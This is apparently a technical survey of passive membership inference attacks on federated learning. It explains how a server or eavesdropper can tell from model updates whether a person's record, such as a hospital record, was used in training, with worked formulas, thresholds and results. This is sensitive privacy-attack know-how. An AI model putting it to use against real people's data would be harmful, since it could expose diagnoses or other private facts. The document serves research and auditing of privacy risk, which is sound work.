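# Passive membership inference without shadow data against overparameterised models in federated learning

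## Federated learning, membership inference and the passive observer

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several owners, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own machines and sends only the result to a coordinating server, which combines the results into a global model and returns it for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, which hold photographs and typed text that people may not want to upload. Clients can also be institutions. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), Pati, Baid and colleagues trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a brain tumour, on data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents.

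The privacy argument for federated learning is that participants share updates computed from their records, not the raw records themselves. An update can hold no more information than the records did, but it can still reveal a great deal. McMahan and colleagues warned that in a simple model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of the update reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning (2019)*, a survey of the field, found no formal guarantee of privacy in the basic method. Even so, of the 68 federated cancer-imaging studies that Shi, Li and Cai (2026) reviewed in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, 52.9% relied only on keeping the data local. Only 10.3% used differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on the result and adds noise.

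### One round of training

At the start of round $t$, the server chooses some clients and sends each of them the model's current parameters $w_t$, the numbers that training adjusts.

The client runs the model on its records and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. It can then compute a per-record gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the loss on that record would change if that parameter changed. Moving the parameters a small step against this gradient makes the model fit the record better. The gradient also depends on the current parameters, so the same record yields a different gradient later in training.

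What happens next depends on the protocol. In FedSGD, the client averages its per-record gradients and sends the average. For client $k$ with $n_k$ records $(x_i, y_i)$ and loss $\ell$, that is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \nabla \ell(w_t; x_i, y_i).$$

The server weights each client by its share of all $n$ records and takes one step of size $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k.$$

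McMahan and colleagues averaged over all of a client's records. In later descriptions, such as the one in *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), the client uses only one batch of those records. The difference matters to an observer because a record can belong to the client and still be missing from a given round's batch.

FedSGD needs many rounds, and each round is slow over a phone connection. In FedAvg, each client takes many small steps on its own copy of the model before it sends anything. A client with 600 records that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 240 steps. It then sends its new parameters, or the change from the old ones, and the server averages what it gets from all the clients. McMahan and colleagues reported that FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

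Now put an observer on the line. Under FedSGD the observer sees $w_t$ go down and $g_k$ come back. If it holds some record of interest, it can compute that record's gradient at the very same $w_t$ and compare like with like. Under FedAvg it sees only where the client started and where it ended:

$$w^{k}_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta \sum_{s=0}^{S-1} \nabla \ell(w^{(s)}; b_s),$$

where $b_s$ is the batch at step $s$, $S$ is the number of steps and $w^{(0)} = w_t$. With 240 steps, 239 of the gradients in this sum come from parameters that the observer never saw. Zhao and colleagues count this as a real help to privacy. There is something on the other side of the scale, though: after 20 full passes every record of the client has gone into the update 20 times, so a member can no longer escape notice by missing the batch.

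### The question and the harm

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a given record was in a client's training data. The attacker already has the record and its label, and does not try to reconstruct any data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The attacker wins by correctly identifying which it received. In the federated version, the attacker also has the messages exchanged during training.

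Some attacks try to determine only whether any client in the federation trained on a record. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, distinguish these from attacks that also identify the client, which they consider more serious. If several hospitals train a COVID-19 model together, identifying the client reveals where a patient was treated, and so roughly where the patient lives. An attacker who infers membership from one client's updates already knows which client held the record.

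Revealing only that a record was in the training set can do harm. Suppose a hospital helps to train a model that predicts survival with one particular cancer from age, district and routine blood values. No record mentions cancer, but everyone in the training set has it. An insurer that holds someone's blood values from an ordinary check-up would learn their diagnosis if it learned that their record was a member. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) puts the chance that a random person in Spain receives a cancer diagnosis in a given year at about 1 in 166, whereas a reliable membership inference would make the insurer nearly certain of this person's diagnosis.

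The harm depends heavily on who is in the training set and what the attacker already knows. A cancer-prediction model, the example Bai and colleagues give, normally needs data from healthy people too, so membership reveals much less about any one person than if everyone in the data had cancer. All the patients in the glioblastoma federation have the disease, but an attacker who already holds a patient's tumour scan hardly needs a membership test to learn the diagnosis, and would mostly learn which hospital took part in the patient's care.

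In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) distinguish privacy loss from what a model is meant to reveal, such as a link between certain blood values and a disease. The privacy loss is whatever an attacker learns about a person that a model trained on other people's records would not have revealed.

### Who can watch

| Observer | What it receives | Whose data it can test |
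|---|---|---|
| Server | Every chosen client's update, separately, in each round | Any client, by name |
| Eavesdropper on one link | The parameters sent to one client and the update that client returns | That client |
| Another client | The global model in the rounds it joins, and its own update | The other clients taken together |

The server is the best-placed observer, unless secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, shows it only the sum of the updates. "Server" here means anyone with full access to that machine, including an intruder. In an experiment by Nasr and colleagues, four clients trained DenseNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. A server that only read the updates correctly identified whether a picture was in the training data 79.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A client that only read the global model was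 correct 72.2% of the time.

The client's view gets worse as the federation grows, since its target's contribution is averaged with more others. With only two clients, each can subtract its own share from the average and recover the other's. In tests with another image classifier, AlexNet, Nasr and colleagues saw a client's attack accuracy drop from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. However, all these attackers had the large advantage of already knowing part of the training set, which they used to train their attack. Attackers without such knowledge often use shadow data, which resembles the client's data, to train their own models and practise the attack on them.

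The eavesdropper is the most important observer for the attacks in this report. Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, assume an attacker who reads the messages between one client and the server. *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* assumes the same observer, but without access to any private data. Encrypting the channel usually stops eavesdropping. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) acknowledges this but still assumes open channels, arguing that encrypting every message of a long training run adds substantial overhead. That argument is weak for a handful of hospitals. But encryption in transit doesn't protect against a curious server, which receives everything an eavesdropper could read on the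 link and can therefore run the same attacks.

### Passive and active attackers

A passive attacker reads the protocol's messages without changing them, while an active attacker changes parameters or updates so that the other side reveals more. Nasr and colleagues' active attacker alters the parameters to make the model fit the target record worse, then sends them out. The client's own training quickly restores the fit if the record is a member, but changes it little otherwise. A malicious server can also cut a client off from the others' contributions, so that the client's model memorises more of its own data. Combining the two methods raised the server's attack accuracy on DenseNet from 79.2% to 87.3%.

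The active attack that gains those extra eight points also leaves evidence, because the damaged parameters reach the client and someone could in principle check them. A passive attack leaves no such trace, since the messages are bit for bit the same as in a run without an attacker. All the extra work happens on the attacker's own computer, possibly months later from a saved copy.

Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, tested how well an honest server can detect dishonest clients. The server sends every client a secret test batch and checks the gradient it returns. This exposed clients that had altered the model, unless they kept a clean copy to answer from. The only sign of a passive client was its response time. A timing check caught the attacker when network conditions were steady but flagged honest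 clients when delays varied. A more cautious version flagged fewer honest clients but missed the attacker entirely. Robust detection of passive inference remains an open problem. A client has even less evidence when the server is the passive observer, because it cannot see what the server does with an update after receiving it.

### Measuring an attack

The attacker scores each candidate record and labels it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members labelled as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members labelled as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

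Accuracy is the share of correct answers, usually on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing scores 50%. AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. Both metrics average over everyone in the test set, so they are poor measures of whether the attack can expose any particular person. Researchers therefore also fix the FPR at a small value such as 0.1% and report the TPR at that value.

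A made-up example with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members shows how far apart these numbers can be. Attack A scores 1,000 of the members above everyone else and cannot tell the other 9,000 from the non-members. A random member therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being in the group that outranks every non-member, and otherwise has an even chance of outranking a random non-member. This gives an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Attack B scores 1,000 of the non-members below everyone else and cannot tell the other 9,000 from the members, so its AUC is also 0.55. Each attack's threshold is then set so that it wrongly labels ten non-members, or 0.1%, as members.

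| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best possible accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Non-members flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Members flagged | about 1,009 | about 11 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 10.1% | 0.11% |

Someone on attack A's list is almost certainly a member. Attack B is good at ruling people out as members, but it is useless for identifying members because its list is only about as reliable as a coin toss.

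Carlini and colleagues tested a real counterpart to Attack B, which guesses "member" when the model's loss on a record is low. On an image classifier it was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48% were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. They argued for judging attacks by their performance at extremely low false-positive rates, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still ranks attacks this way.

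The 79.2% accuracy reported by Nasr and colleagues does not show whether the server could confidently identify even one member. They also tested their gradient-pushing attack on only 100 members and 100 non-members, so a single false positive gives an FPR of 1%.

### More parameters than records

A model is overparameterised when it has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training records exactly. Surprisingly, such a model can reach zero error on those records and still do well on new ones. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) starts from this result and examines how much the extra parameters reduce privacy. One of the networks in Kuehne-Schlinkert's tests is an extreme case, with 26,265,601 parameters for 1,950 records of factory quality data, or roughly 13,500 parameters per record. In that network, the gradient of a single record is a list of about 26 million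 numbers. Anyone with the record, its label and the current model can compute this gradient without any other records.

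## What shadow data is for, and what can replace it

An attacker who has computed the target record's gradient, or just the model's prediction for it, still has to decide whether the result indicates membership. Suppose the model gives the record's correct label a probability of 0.97. If members of this training set usually get 0.99 and non-members 0.60, the record is probably a member. But some records are so easy that any model trained for the task would get them right, and for those 0.97 is an ordinary score for a non-member. The attacker therefore needs a reference for how members and non-members tend to score on this model.

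A reference from one model can be useless on another. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri et al. (2016) attacked models they had trained through Google's prediction service. One model, which sorted shoppers into 100 types by their purchases, was right on 99.9% of its training records but only 65.9% of new ones. Of the records the attack labelled as members, 93.5% were members. Another model, which predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, was about equally accurate on training records (84.8%) and new ones (84.2%). Only 50.3% of the records the attack labelled as members were members, which is no better than guessing.

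### Shadow training

Shokri and colleagues could not look inside the target's training set, so they built models whose training sets they did know. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect shadow data, which has the same format as the target's training data and comes from a similar population.
2. Train several shadow models on different parts of it, in the same way as the target model or through the same commercial service.
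3. Run each shadow model on its own training records and mark the outputs "in". Run it on equally many records that it has never seen and mark those outputs "out".
4. Train a classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out". Shokri and colleagues trained one for each class, because a model's outputs depend heavily on the true class.
5. Run the target model on the target record and give the output to the attack model.

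Shadow-model attacks assume that similar models trained on similar data behave similarly on their members. If the shadow models memorise much more or much less than the target, the attack model learns the wrong boundary.

But the shadow data doesn't have to be real. For the shopping model, Shokri and colleagues also made up records by drawing each product independently according to how often shoppers buy it. Precision, the share of flagged records that are members, fell from 93.5% with real data to 79.5%. They then generated records without any outside information, starting from a random record, changing a few features at a time, and keeping the changes that made the target model more confident in a chosen class. Each record took about 156 queries. Shadow models trained on 30,000 of these records gave a precision of 89.6%, but the attack found only 52.6% of the members, down from 99.4% with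 real data. It failed badly on rare classes, and Shokri and colleagues warned that the search might not work for high-resolution images.

An attack that needs none of the attacker's own data is as old as shadow training. The large number of queries it requires would matter little in federated learning, because an eavesdropper has the parameters and can run the model as often as it likes.

The attack model can also be much simpler. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that labelling a record as a member whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold is nearly as accurate as using a neural network trained with shadow models. The attacker then needs only the threshold as a reference, but still has to find a way to set it.

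### Passive federated attacks that need a reference set

In their federated tests, Nasr and colleagues took the reference from the client's own data. Their attack model is a neural network that takes the target record's gradients, layer outputs, loss and label from five rounds of training. For CIFAR-100, they trained it on 15,000 known members, half of the client's 30,000 records, and 5,000 known non-members. A passive server's attack was 85.1% accurate against AlexNet. Its accuracy was 72.4% on Purchase100, a version of the shopping data, and 66.4% on Texas100, which holds hospital discharge records.

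An attacker who already holds half of a hospital's records has little left to infer, but the attack may not need that many. In tests on a fully trained AlexNet outside federated learning, Nasr and colleagues cut the known members from 25,000 to 10,000 and the known non-members from 5,000 to 2,000, and accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 73.2%. They also tried giving the attacker an unlabelled mix of members and non-members. A neural network compressed each record's gradients and outputs to one number, and a clustering step then split the records into two groups. They took the group with the smaller gradients to be the members, since training pushes a member's gradient towards zero. This method reached 75.0% accuracy on AlexNet, compared with 70.5% for a shadow model.

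Zari and colleagues kept the known members but threw away most of the measurements. Their attacker records only the probability that the client's model gives to the correct label, at each observed round, and a small neural network classifies the resulting series. They trained it on 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members and compared it with the attack of Nasr and colleagues, in a federation of four clients:

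| | Nasr and colleagues | Zari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 with AlexNet | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 with DenseNet | 79.2% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy, Purchase100 | 72.4% | 60.1% |
| Memory for the attack model | 0.5 to 1.4 GB | about 1 MB |
| Multiply-and-add operations | 0.7 to 1.9 billion | 6,660 |

Zari and colleagues' attack, which uses the correct-label probability, was more accurate than Nasr and colleagues' gradient-based attack on images but much less accurate on shopping records. Observing 30 rounds instead of five raised its accuracy on the shopping records to only 62.3%, so the gradients probably contain membership information there that the correct-label probability does not. Both attacks also worked better after long training. When the attacker saw only rounds 5 to 25 of AlexNet's training instead of rounds 100 to 300, accuracy dropped to 64.0%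 for Zari and colleagues' attack and 57.4% for Nasr and colleagues'.

*An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, from December 2025, returns to shadow training so that the attack needs no known members. In every round, the server trains a copy of the global model on shadow data, just as the client trains on its private data. It then computes the length of each shadow record's gradient in the model's last layer. After ten rounds, the server uses the ten lengths per record to fit a logistic regression that separates the records it trained on from the rest. To attack the client, it computes the same lengths for the target record on the client's models. With three clients of 10,000 records each, a server that only read the updates was 89% accurate on CIFAR-100. On Purchase100, with 20 rounds, it was 71% accurate.

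This is a weaker assumption than knowing thousands of the client's records, but the server must still know the client's population well enough to produce similar records. The paper also gives a reason for caution about published attack scores. An earlier attack, CS-MIA, had reported outstanding results from series of confidence scores, but its code shuffled the records between rounds, so a single series mixed scores from different records. A corrected version did worse than originally reported, though it still reached 87% on CIFAR-100.

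### What can stand in for the reference

Bai and colleagues sort federated attacks by the signal they use, into those that read the updates directly and those that follow a trend over rounds. These groups are a poor guide to how much data an attacker needs, because the attack of Zari and colleagues follows a trend and needs thousands of known members, while other trend attacks need none. For an attacker without shadow data, it is more useful to sort attacks by what they use in place of the missing reference.

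One possible substitute for shadow data is the geometry of gradients. The attacks in *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* rely on a prediction that gradients of different records in a large model are nearly at right angles, so a non-member's gradient should also be nearly at right angles to the update. Another substitute is updates from clients other than the target, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *FedMIA*. According to *United We Defend* (2026), the attack uses these updates to estimate how a non-member scores in each round. Only an observer who sees several clients' updates, normally the server, can do this. The remaining substitutes are change over time, altered copies of the target record, and generated data.

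**Change over rounds.** Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, let each record serve as its own reference. The attacker notes the model's confidence in the record's label after each round and fits a straight line. If $c_u$ is the confidence in round $u$, the slope after $t$ rounds is

$$b_t = \frac{12}{t(t^2-1)} \sum_{u=1}^{t} \left(u - \frac{t+1}{2}\right) c_u.$$

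A steep slope points to a member, because confidence rises faster on records that the model trains on.

In a made-up example, a model's confidence on a difficult member rises over five rounds from 0.20 through 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 to 0.90. Its confidence on an easy non-member rises from 0.90 through 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95 to 0.96. Final confidence would rank the non-member higher, but the slopes, 0.18 for the member and 0.015 for the non-member, rank them correctly.

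Chang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with four clients, using the models that the clients sent back. The attack found 12.8% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, and 54.4% at 1%, without training an attack model or computing gradients. But the target was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training images and 34% on new ones. On CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 72%, the attack found 3.0% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. It found only 0.56% at the same FPR against the global CIFAR-10 model trained with FedSGD, though that model had reached only 53.6% test accuracy after 2,000 rounds.

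The attack is fully passive, and an eavesdropper on one link can see everything it measures, but setting its threshold requires data from non-members. Chang and colleagues designed the method for clients who want to check their own exposure, and such a client has spare records and knows which ones it trained on. An outsider would have to find suitable non-members. The number of non-members matters a good deal. At an FPR of 0.5% on the global CIFAR-10 model, the attack found 0.5% of the members when the threshold was set with 100 non-members, which is no better than chance, compared with 5.5% for 500 non-members and 6.5% for 5,000. The result for 100 is unsurprising, since 0.5% of 100 records is only half a record.

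**Altered copies.** *Res-MIA* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) compares the target picture with blurred versions of itself. The attacker shrinks the picture, enlarges it to its original size, and repeats this with ever coarser versions, querying the model each time. The premise is that a model's confidence on its training pictures depends partly on fine detail, so it should fall faster on members as that detail disappears. The score is the average loss of confidence per step.

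This attack needs only the final global model's outputs and doesn't alter the protocol. Because it doesn't read updates, it doesn't reveal which client held the record. Against a ResNet-18 image classifier that ten clients had trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a plain confidence threshold. When it caught 80% of the members, it also flagged 19% of the non-members. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki tested one model on one dataset and report no result at a very low false positive rate.

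There is also something odd about the score. In a sum of successive drops every intermediate value cancels, which leaves

$$S = \frac{f(x_0) - f(x_K)}{K},$$

where $f(x_0)$ is the confidence on the original picture and $f(x_K)$ the confidence on the coarsest copy. After five halvings, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a single pixel, so the coarsest copy is one flat colour. The speed of the collapse in between therefore has no effect. Nor should the method of enlarging matter much, since one pixel gives the same flat picture either way. Yet Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki report that the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.72 when they enlarged the copies with smooth interpolation instead of solid blocks. Their explanation is that smoothing hides the loss of detail, which cannot apply to a flat colour. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that altered copies can replace a reference.

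**Generated data.** *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that inspect microscope images of computer chips. These models perform segmentation: they label every pixel, so the "label" of an image is a whole mask. Chip makers guard their images closely, and public pictures make poor shadow data. An attacker can more easily get standard-cell layouts, which are drawings of the small circuits that designers reuse in many chips.

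The attacker intercepts a client's update and divides it by a guessed learning rate to estimate the client's gradient. It then starts from a random image, pairs it with a layout as the label, and adjusts the image over 4,000 steps to make its gradient resemble the client's. It does this once with a layout from a chip's metal layer and once with a layout from its diffusion layer, where the transistors sit. The layout that matches the client's real data should give the better reconstruction. When a client held metal images, the average overlap between reconstruction and layout was 0.72 with metal layouts and 0.59 with diffusion layouts. The AUC was 0.887 for clients with metal images and 0.980 for clients with diffusion images.

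Adding a term to the optimisation raised the figure for metal to 0.975. The best weight for that term depended on which layer the client held, which is what the attacker is trying to find out, but a compromise weight gave more than 0.95 for both layers.

The attack by Lee and colleagues is passive because it only intercepts messages. Calling it "data-free" overstates the case, because the layouts provide much of the information that normally comes from shadow data. More importantly, the attack identifies the kind of chip image a client trained on, not whether a particular image was in the training set. Two different images of the same layer would both count as "members". The experiment was also small, with two clients and 50 synthetic images each, and in larger training sets each image has less influence on the update.

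### How much "no auxiliary data" leaves out

Attacks that dispense with shadow data still require quite a lot:

| Attack | Target record | Label | Access to the model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and gradient-difference attacks | Exact record | True label | Parameters and updates | Set with non-members in tests by Chang and colleagues |
| Slope attack of Chang and colleagues | Exact record | True label | Model outputs in every round | Set with non-members |
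| Res-MIA | Exact picture | Not needed | Final model's outputs | No rule given |
| Hardware attack of Lee and colleagues | A layout of the right kind | The layout serves as the label | Parameters and updates | Average score over both kinds of layout |

The need for the exact record is the easiest of these requirements to overlook. In the cancer example, if the hospital trained on blood values from a different day than the insurer's, or rescaled them in a way the insurer doesn't know, the insurer is testing a record that was never in the training set. A negative result would then not be evidence that the patient's data was left out of training.

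The label can be just as hard to get. The hospital's model predicts survival, and the insurer may well not know how long the patient lived after the blood test. Zari and colleagues' attack on AlexNet was 87.9% accurate with the correct label, but accuracy fell to 78.6% when they replaced the correct-label probability with a measure of the model's overall uncertainty, which requires no label. An attack based on gradients has no such simple fallback, because computing the gradient requires a label. The attacker could try every possible label and keep the highest score, but that also gives each non-member many more chances to score high by luck.

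An eavesdropper or server is assumed to have the parameters already, so it meets that requirement without extra work. Setting the threshold is the step that tends to require outside data. An AUC needs no threshold, so a paper can report a high AUC for an attack that nobody could use on a single record without further information. Lee and colleagues avoid outside data by using the average of the scores from both kinds of layout as the threshold, but this presupposes that the client holds one kind and not the other. If the client held neither, the average would still split the scores into apparent members and non-members.

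The cosine and gradient-difference attacks also need auxiliary data. They use one layer of the model, and according to Chang and colleagues, they use a set of non-members to find the layer where the score varies least. *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* rules out only private auxiliary data, so public records that no client trained on would be allowed.

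Non-members are much easier to get than members. An attacker can use records created after training ended, or its own records if it has never given them to a client, and it doesn't need to train anything on them. But the records must resemble the client's data. Chang and colleagues used photographs of house numbers to set the threshold for CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle pictures. At an FPR of 0.5%, the attack found no members with 1,000 of these photographs and 3.9% of members with 5,000. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it found 6.5%.

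## Why gradients of different records are nearly orthogonal in large models

*Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* (Jiacheng Li, Ninghui Li and Bruno Ribeiro, 2023) relies on a non-member's gradient being nearly orthogonal to the update.

The usual measure of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

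It is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they point opposite ways, and 0 when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. The argument runs as follows:

1. A client's update is roughly a sum of per-record gradients.
2. Near parameters that do well on new records, these gradients behave like independent isotropic random vectors. "Independent" means that one record's gradient gives no hint of another's, and "isotropic" means that no direction is more likely than any other.
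3. In a space with very many dimensions, two such vectors are almost orthogonal.
4. Each record therefore adds to the sum along a direction of its own, where the other records add almost nothing, and an attacker who knows that direction can look for the contribution.

Zhao and colleagues restate the attacker's task as deciding, from the sum of a set of largely unknown orthogonal vectors, whether the set includes the target record's gradient. Their survey shares two authors with the attack paper.

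It is a mathematical fact that random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and a FedSGD update is exactly an average of per-record gradients. The attack also depends on gradients behaving like random vectors, which is an empirical observation about image classifiers.

### The geometry

If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the other vector's first coordinate. That vector's squared coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each has mean $1/d$. The first coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, and the angle varies widely. With a million dimensions it falls to 0.001, so the angle is typically within about 0.06 degrees of a right angle.

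Now let a client average $n$ gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, all of length $L$ and orthogonal to one another. By Pythagoras, the average $u$ has length $L/\sqrt{n}$. The product $g_1 \cdot u$ is $L^2/n$, because every term except the record's own vanishes. A member's cosine with the update is therefore

$$\cos(g_1, u) = \frac{L^2/n}{L \cdot L/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A non-member's gradient is just another random direction, so its cosine is 0, give or take $1/\sqrt{d}$. The member's cosine varies by about the same amount, since the other gradients are only nearly orthogonal to it. Dividing the gap of $1/\sqrt{n}$ by this spread gives a separation of

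$$\frac{1/\sqrt{n}}{1/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

standard deviations.

With $n = 1{,}000$ records, a member's cosine is 0.032, an angle of 88.2 degrees. That hardly looks different from 90, but in a million dimensions the spread is only 0.001, and the member stands about 32 standard deviations away from the non-members. In 1,000 dimensions the spread is itself 0.032 and the separation is 1. If both groups of scores follow a bell curve, the separation fixes the attack's success, with

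$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \sqrt{d/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For 1,000 records this gives:

| Dimensions | Spread of the cosine | Separation | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 32 | 1.00 | 100% |

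Between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions the attack goes from identifying almost nobody to identifying half of the members with very few false alarms.

Here $n$ counts every record in the sum, whichever client owns it. If an observer sees only the average over four equally large clients, $n is four times as large as it would be for one client's update, which halves the separation.

### An older attack on published averages

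Genetics researchers used the same statistics before anyone applied them to federated learning. A study might publish, for each of $d$ positions in the genome, the share of its participants who carry a certain variant. This list is the average of the $n$ participants' records, each a list of zeros and ones. Homer and colleagues (2008) and Sankararaman and colleagues (2009) showed how to detect one person in such an average, as Azize and Basu (2024) recount in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* Both groups used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the published average is if the person took part with how probable it is if they did not.

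*Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork et al., 2015) uses a simpler score. It subtracts the record of one reference person from the target's record, where both people come from the same population, and multiplies the difference by the published average, position by position. This was enough to trace some individuals even when the average was noisy. Researchers call such methods tracing attacks. A FedSGD update is also a published average, with model parameters in place of genome positions, and each round produces a new one.

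Azize and Basu worked out how well the best possible test can do against an average. For a record $z$ from a population with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in coordinate $j$, the separation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}.$$

The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the record is, with each coordinate scaled by its own spread. Its average over the population is $d$, so a typical record again gives $\sqrt{d/n}$. The more unusual a record is, the easier it is to detect. In simulations with 1,000 records of 5,000 binary values each, the measured trade-off between true and false positives closely followed the prediction, even for the hardest record. The derivation assumes that the coordinates are independent, which is not guaranteed for the entries of a gradient.

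This test requires $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which in practice the attacker has to estimate from reference records. But if gradients are isotropic, their mean is zero and their spread is the same in every direction. The best test is then the inner product of the target's gradient and the update, and the attacker has nothing to estimate. In effect, Li, Li and Ribeiro replace the reference data with an assumption about the shape of the gradient distribution, so any error in this assumption becomes an error in the attack's reference.

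*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) derived the optimal test for gradients themselves. For one training step on a large batch without added noise, it also found that the separation grows as $\sqrt{d/n}$. Its attack estimates the mean and covariance of the gradients (how their entries vary together) from background records instead of assuming isotropy. The attack performed as predicted on simulated gradients with known mean and covariance, but fell short on real gradients because the estimates were noisy. The models that produced the real gradients had only 650 to 2,580 trainable parameters, so the experiments support the formula where $d$ is around a thousand but offer little evidence about a million.

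Both derivations assume the averages are roughly bell-shaped. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tests this on 4,000 batch averages per dataset, along the direction its attack uses. With ordinary training, the averages showed no sign of departing from a bell curve on CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100 (p-values of 0.40 and 0.83). On Fashion-MNIST the p-value was 0.008, so truly bell-shaped data would look this irregular less than 1% of the time. The CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100 results don't settle whether the far tail fits a bell curve, because only about four of 4,000 averages should lie beyond the 0.1% point, where a cautious attacker puts the threshold.

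The idea that a record's gradient leaves a trace in a sum also applies to a finished model. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses a theory of which solutions neural networks reach during training to find the records whose gradients best reconstruct the trained parameters. It needs only the final weights, without reference models or updates.

### The measured cosines

Li, Li and Ribeiro checked the orthogonality claim on AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs, or passes through the data. They computed the cosine between the gradients of two different pictures, for three kinds of pairs:

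| Pair | Why it matters to the attack |
|---|---|
| Two members | Gradients in the same update should not blur one another |
| A member and a non-member | A non-member should pick up nothing from the update |
| Two non-members | Orthogonality should not be a side effect of training on the records |

Zhao and colleagues reprint the three distributions as a representative example of orthogonality between the gradients of different records. The pairs of one member and one non-member matter most, because they show directly how a non-member's gradient relates to the member gradients that make up an update.

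However, the survey gives no mean or standard deviation for any of the three, and the attack's success depends on both. Standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.001 would both look like a narrow spike at zero on a plot that runs from −1 to 1, but for a client with 10,000 records, the first gives a separation of 1 and the second a separation of 10. A small shift in the mean also matters, because it accumulates over the thousands of pairs that an update adds up.

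The test also covers one network at one late point in training, so the cosines don't show whether gradients are nearly orthogonal in the first rounds. Li, Li and Ribeiro restrict their claim to image classification and to parameters that generalise well, and language models may behave quite differently.

### Effective dimension

The $d$ in $\sqrt{d/n}$ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, rather than the number of parameters. If every gradient in a million-dimensional space lies in the same 1,000-dimensional subspace, the cosines spread as they would in 1,000 dimensions, and the separation for 1,000 records is 1 instead of about 32.

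Gradients usually vary more in some directions than in others, so the count needs weights. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance along the $j$-th independent direction. For gradients with mean zero, the cosine spreads by about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

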